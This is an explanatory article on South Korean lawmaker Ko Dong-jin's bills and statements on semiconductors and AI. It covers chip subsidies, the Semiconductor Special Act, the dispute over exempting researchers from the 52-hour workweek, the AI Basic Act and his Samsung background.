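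Ko also takes part in routine partisan disputes. In August, Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party's leader, raised the possibility of impeaching the chief justice and called him "Mr Cho Hee-dae", without his title. Ko replied on Facebook that this was undignified for the leader of a governing party and asked why the public should have to feel ashamed on Kim's behalf, according to the news agency Newspim.

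## Bills and public statements on semiconductors and AI

Two weeks after the April 2024 election, before he took his seat, Ko told The Asia Business Daily that he wanted a special act to support the chip industry. He introduced one that June as his first bill. It was one of several competing bills that led to the Semiconductor Special Act, which the Assembly passed in January 2026. The law contains much of what Ko asked for, but not the exemption for research staff from the 52-hour workweek, which he is still pursuing. He has given lectures and interviews on AI but has had little visible part in the main AI laws.

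### The 2024 chip bill

In April 2024, Ko described a plan mainly for companies building chip factories. He wanted the state to subsidise new plants at levels comparable to those in competing countries, and to help provide trained staff, water and electricity. He named Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong and Yongin, all south of Seoul. Samsung makes chips in Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong, and both Samsung and its rival SK hynix have large projects in Yongin. The June bill also provided for a special committee to strengthen the industry's competitiveness.

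Ko called the power supply a very serious problem and said common sense put running chip factories ahead of renewable energy. A chip plant runs day and night, and even a short power cut can ruin the chips in production, so it needs a supply that does not depend on the weather. Demand from some large customers, including Apple, for suppliers to use renewable power complicates the choice.

Koreans have long called chips "the rice of industry", meaning its staple food, but Ko said they had become "the weapon of the nation". Remarks he made in October 2024 suggest what he meant. He recalled that the United States had restrained Japan through the 1985 Plaza Accord, which raised the value of the yen, and that South Korea had taken advantage of the opportunity. He thought American pressure on China could create another. The comparison is limited because Samsung and SK hynix have factories in China,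 which American export controls also affect.

### Direct subsidies for chip designers

Ko made those remarks in a lecture to the PPP's first-term members on 29 October 2024. He brought 55 slides and a model of a wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung alumnus Kodongjin*, he argued that South Korea's fabless companies, which design chips and pay other firms to manufacture them, could not grow without direct subsidies.

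His reason was the cost of making a first sample, which is 10 billion won (about $7 million) with an advanced 5-nanometre process. Ko said venture capital alone could not cover this. A start-up has to spend the money before it has anything to sell, and may have to spend it again if the sample has a fault. Ko's model was MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer of phone chips. He credited its growth to state support and to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms. He said South Korea offered only tax relief and cheap loans, while China and Japan were investing huge amounts.

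The argument is strong against tax relief, which does little for a start-up with no profits to tax. It is less convincing that subsidies would produce a Korean MediaTek, because a chip designer also needs customers, and money for samples does not provide them.

Ko said he urgently needed the finance ministry's cooperation, and he got some of it. Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Government and Ruling Party Agree on Semiconductor Special Act* reported that month that the government and the PPP had tentatively agreed that the act would allow financial support in general terms without mentioning direct subsidies. This left room for payments that worked like subsidies. The PPP's official bill, introduced on 11 November, did name subsidies but let the government decide whether to pay them, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Democratic Party Proposes Party Bill on Semiconductor Special Act*,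 whose English headline names the wrong party.

### From the bills to the Semiconductor Special Act

The November bill also exempted research staff from the 52-hour week, and this clause delayed the rest of the bill for more than a year. On 26 November Ko urged the Democratic Party's leaders to pass the bill with the clause in it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Alum Godongjin*. The Democratic Party had the majority and wanted the law without the clause. In February 2025 the bill failed in a subcommittee, and each party blamed the other, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Special Act Stalls Amid 52-Hour Workweek Dispute*.

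The Democratic Party then put a chip bill on the fast track, a procedure that sets a time limit for each stage. By autumn 2025 the PPP's own committee on chips and AI was proposing to pass the uncontroversial parts first and deal with working hours separately, according to Asia Business Daily's *Opposition Semiconductor Committee*. The Assembly passed the act on 29 January 2026.

| Subject | What Ko asked for | What the act contains |
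|---|---|---|
| Money | Subsidies for new plants and for fabless companies | A special account to fund the industry until 2036 |
| Power and water | State help with supply | State support for power, water and roads at chip clusters |
| Coordination | A special committee on competitiveness | A special committee under the president |
| Working hours | An exemption for research staff | No exemption |

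The act also speeds up public works for the clusters. Asia Business Daily's *Special Semiconductor Act to Strengthen K-Semiconductor Competitiveness Passes Cabinet Meeting* mentioned exemptions from the preliminary feasibility study, the cost-benefit test that large public projects normally must pass. The parties agreed to pursue an exemption on working hours through separate legislation, according to Financial News' *[Editorial] Semiconductor Special Act Finally Passes After Many Twists and Turns* (2026).

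Ko can claim an early part in this law but not its authorship. The Assembly passed a merged text, and the Asia Business Daily article *Jinwook Jung's "Special Act on Strengthening and Supporting the Semiconductor Industry"* credited it to a Democratic Party member from Gwangju, in the south-west. Both parties also wanted to help with power and water.

Ko's most distinct contribution came afterwards, when the trade ministry was writing the detailed rules. The ministry was considering requiring chip clusters to be outside Greater Seoul, which could have denied the Yongin cluster help with power and water. Ko argued that a blanket exclusion would make clusters harder for suppliers and researchers to reach. On 23 June 2026 the ministry told his office that it would favour other regions instead of excluding the capital area, according to *Opposition lawmaker Ko* (Yoon, 2026). Yoon described Ko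 as a member of the public administration and security committee. The article's information seems to have come from Ko's office, so it may leave out others who pressed for the same change.

### The dispute over the 52-hour week

South Korean law allows 40 regular hours of work a week and 12 of overtime. Employers can already exceed this limit in some cases, including through a scheme called special extended work, which requires the employee's consent and the labour ministry's approval. The dispute is over whether researchers need a broader exemption.

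In November 2024, Ko complained that people at South Korean companies had to leave work to stay within the 52-hour weekly limit. The semiconductor engineers' society made a fuller case for change in a statement in August 2026. *반도체공학회 "연구개발직 주52시간 개선 필요"* (박, 2026) reported the statement as the first public support from chip academics. The society said that researchers absorbed in a problem may work more than 52 hours in one week and need fewer than 40 in another, so managers should judge results instead of time. It also said that judging people by results could be a heavy burden on them, and that companies would owe them fair pay and closer attention to their health. The society's president, Choi Ki-young, had been science minister in a Democratic Party government, so the change has some support outside Ko's side of politics.

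Employers stress how few people an exemption from the 52-hour workweek limit would affect. Lee Dong-geun of the Korea Enterprises Federation described a version covering only chip researchers in Honam who wanted it. In Edaily's *호남 반도체 R&D 인력만이라도 주52시간 규제 풀자* (2026), Lee said this group was less than 0.1 percent of all workers and that refusing even this version would please only Chinese companies. The consent condition may protect employees less than it seems to, since they can find it hard to refuse a manager who decides their pay and promotion.

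The unions object to both the long hours and the precedent. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions expected long hours without overtime pay. *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash* (Yi, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Trade Unions said limits on work exist to protect health and job security, and that exceptions for special zones "will inevitably become the norm". The employers' figure of 0.1 percent does not address the concern about precedent, because the unions are worried about which workers would be exempted next. In December 2025, a PPP lawmaker had already proposed exempting AI developers as well.

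Park Hong-bae of the Democratic Party asked what was wrong with the existing exceptions and wanted employers and unions to discuss concrete proposals before the Assembly changed the law, as Asia Business Daily's *Park Hong-bae "Semiconductor Act's 52-Hour Workweek Exemption Clause..."* reported. Labour ministry figures offer some support for his question, as employers filed only 62 applications for special extended work in chip research in a year and a half, according to Asia Business Daily's *[52-Hour Workweek Debate] "Calls for Semiconductor Rule Relaxation..."*.

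If the limit on working hours were stopping research every week, one would expect companies to request approval to exceed it far more often. Companies could reply that the procedure is too slow for urgent work, or that they rely on other flexible schedules, but faster approval might then solve much of the problem without a general exemption.

### Ko's July 2026 bill and the south-western zone

In the summer of 2026, the Lee government began to consider an exemption. On 29 June it announced several large industrial projects, including an 800 trillion won chip cluster in the south-west. By the end of July the trade ministry was drafting proposals to lift the 52-hour weekly limit for chip researchers there. Six months earlier, the Democratic Party had led the effort to keep such a clause out of the Semiconductor Special Act.

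According to Edaily's *고동진 "호남만 주 52시간 제외? 민주당 내로남불"* (2026), Ko accused the Democratic Party of a double standard over a plan to exempt only the Honam region from the 52-hour workweek. He called the plan a favour to one region and introduced a bill that would exempt chip researchers wherever they work.

He had a point about consistency. If the limit harms chip research or long hours damage health, the harm is the same in Hwaseong as in Gwangju. A regional exemption makes more sense as an incentive to move, since companies need a reason to leave the area around Seoul, where their suppliers and staff already are. But then researchers would be working longer hours to serve regional policy. Ko's bill avoids the inconsistency by covering many more people, though this also strengthens the unions' objection to it.

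Both union federations opposed the regional version anyway and promised on 3 August to block it, The Korea Times' *Labor unions slam alleged gov't move to ease 52-hour workweek rules* (2026) reported. The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, told lawmakers on 13 October that talks between unions, employers and the government would decide the matter and that he had not fixed the outcome beforehand, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] '호남 반도체' 주 52시간 예외 공방*.

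A week later the Democratic Party put off the decision by preparing two bills. It introduced one with the exemption on 20 October and planned to introduce one without it the next day, according to NewsTomato's *노동계 반발에 '주52시간' 두 갈래 입법…사실상 '특례 적용' 가닥* (2026).

The exemption would apply to people who develop new products or technologies and whose pay is in the top 3 percent. They and their employer could agree in writing to hours, breaks, days off, and night and holiday work outside the limits of the Labor Standards Act. Jung (2026) pointed out in *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* that this goes beyond the 52-hour limit. Other proposals under discussion would let companies in the zones keep employees on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two and use more agency workers in manufacturing.

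According to 김 (2026), in *'주 52시간 예외' 결정 못한 與…"시점 못박지 않고 숙의"*, the party also renamed the "mega special zones" as "super-regional" ones, apparently to avoid the charge of favouring Honam. Ko's objection still stands in part. The bill is meant to spread growth beyond the capital area, so a researcher at a Samsung plant near Seoul would presumably remain under the ordinary limit.

Han Byung-do, the Democratic Party's floor leader, said on 20 October that the Assembly would examine both versions together, without a deadline. In August, Kong and Hwang (2026), in *[Exclusive] Race to Develop Semiconductor and Military Airfield Projects*, had reported that the party planned to enact the law by the end of 2026, but Han's statement cast doubt on that plan. NewsTomato wrote that political observers still expected the exemption to survive. The PPP wanted to use the occasion to loosen the limit more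 generally, so the Democratic Party could probably find the votes even if some of its own members refused.

The parties are closer on electricity. Jung Jin-wook, the Democratic Party member credited with the Semiconductor Special Act, was preparing another bill to cut power prices in the zones by up to half and let companies buy electricity directly from gas-fired plants that also produce heat. Ko had suggested something similar in April.

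### Statements on AI

Ko usually treats AI and chips as one subject. In June 2024, as chair of the PPP's committee on AI and semiconductors, he helped submit four party bills on future industries, including AI and biotechnology, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Democratic Party Proposes Party Bill to Foster Future Industries*. That October he told the first-term members that AI's potential comes from vast amounts of data, which the country should manage as an asset. Ko, whose division had launched the voice assistant Bixby in 2017, admitted he had not expected the AI era to come so quickly.

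Ko made his most detailed proposals in a lecture on 21 February 2025, a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a capable and cheap AI model. He said he bowed his head in gratitude to DeepSeek because it had persuaded the finance ministry to invest in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Asia Business Daily's *Godongjin "Unlock Public Data to Advance AI"* reported that he supported buying graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, and choosing a model to represent the country. He also wanted the state to let private companies train AI on its data, excluding personal information. He thought South Korean services could catch up with foreign ones with a little more development, and named Naver and LG as companies that had made an effort.

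The data proposal was the most practical of these, because the state already holds the material and private publishers were suing AI companies for using theirs. Its weak point is privacy, since someone can sometimes identify people in medical or tax records by combining the details left after names are removed. The government was also already planning to release more data for training.

Both sides soon supported the idea of a national model. In August 2025 the Lee government chose five teams, including Naver's and LG's, to compete to build one.

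Ko has made much the same case about working hours in AI as in the chip industry. On 11 December 2025 Kim So-hee, also of the PPP, introduced a bill to exempt AI developers from working-hour limits, with added health protection, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Kim Sohee Proposes Labor Standards Act Amendment*. The newspaper ran a series on the subject and interviewed Ko about the reasons for an exemption in *"Is Korea Still Like That?" NVIDIA Employee's Question Draws a Sigh*.

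### The AI Basic Act

The Assembly passed South Korea's general law on AI on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Much of the law promotes the industry. It requires the government to write an AI plan every three years and to support training data, data centres, small companies and skilled staff.

The rest of the law places duties on companies, which the law firm Shin & Kim summarised in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). Companies must tell users when a product runs on generative AI, which creates text, images or other material, and must label its output. Developers of very large systems must identify and reduce risks and report the results to the science minister. Stricter duties, including human supervision, apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in listed fields that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The maximum fine is only 30 million won,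 about $20,000. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the law does not ban any type of AI outright.

The act merged 19 bills, and Ko was not the lead sponsor of any of them. The Assembly approved it by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions, so he almost certainly voted for it if he was in the chamber. No statement by Ko on the act's duties for companies or on the dangers of AI has been found.

Other members have taken the lead in revising the AI Basic Act. Lawmakers introduced nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Kim Sung-won of the PPP proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that could endanger national security or public safety. An amendment by Lee Hoon-gi of the Democratic Party would write into the law that companies may train AI on non-personal data, a position close to the one in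 Ko's 2025 lecture. According to Digital Today, Ko was also not a lead sponsor of the six bills behind a separate act on AI data centres, although that act deals with electricity, one of his main concerns.

### Ko's Samsung background

Ko knows the chip industry mainly as a customer. He told the October 2024 audience that he had never developed semiconductors but had watched the market change during more than 15 years in the phone business. Around 2013 and 2014, he noticed graphics processors taking up a growing share of a phone's main chip and did not understand why. This experience helps him judge what a phone maker or a chip designer needs. On working hours, he speaks as someone who managed researchers rather than as one of them.

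Samsung would also gain from much of what Ko proposes. It builds the kind of plants his 2024 bill would have subsidised, employs many of the researchers his 2026 bill would exempt, and has a large project in Yongin. It could also benefit from the subsidies for small chip designers, because it is the only South Korean company that can manufacture their 5-nanometre samples. This does not show that Ko acts on Samsung's behalf, since a lawmaker with no ties to the company could support the same measures to promote exports and jobs. Any Samsung shares he still owned would be a more direct conflict than his former job. Nobody appears to have publicly accused him of a conflict of interest over these bills, and he is not known to have addressed the question.

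A Samsung union wanted to bargain over the company's planned investment in Honam, but the labour ministry said that such management decisions were outside the scope of bargaining unless they affected working conditions. In July 2026 Ko replied that a new plant would affect working conditions because it would mean transfers, relocation allowances and housing support, according to Kim (2026), in *Lee Jae Myung Administration Blocks Samsung's Honam Semiconductor Talks*. He accused the government of reading its own labour law broadly until the law got in the way of its project. Samsung's managers are unlikely to have welcomed Ko's position, but it is only modest evidence of his independence from the company, because the same argument also served his party's campaign against the Honam cluster.
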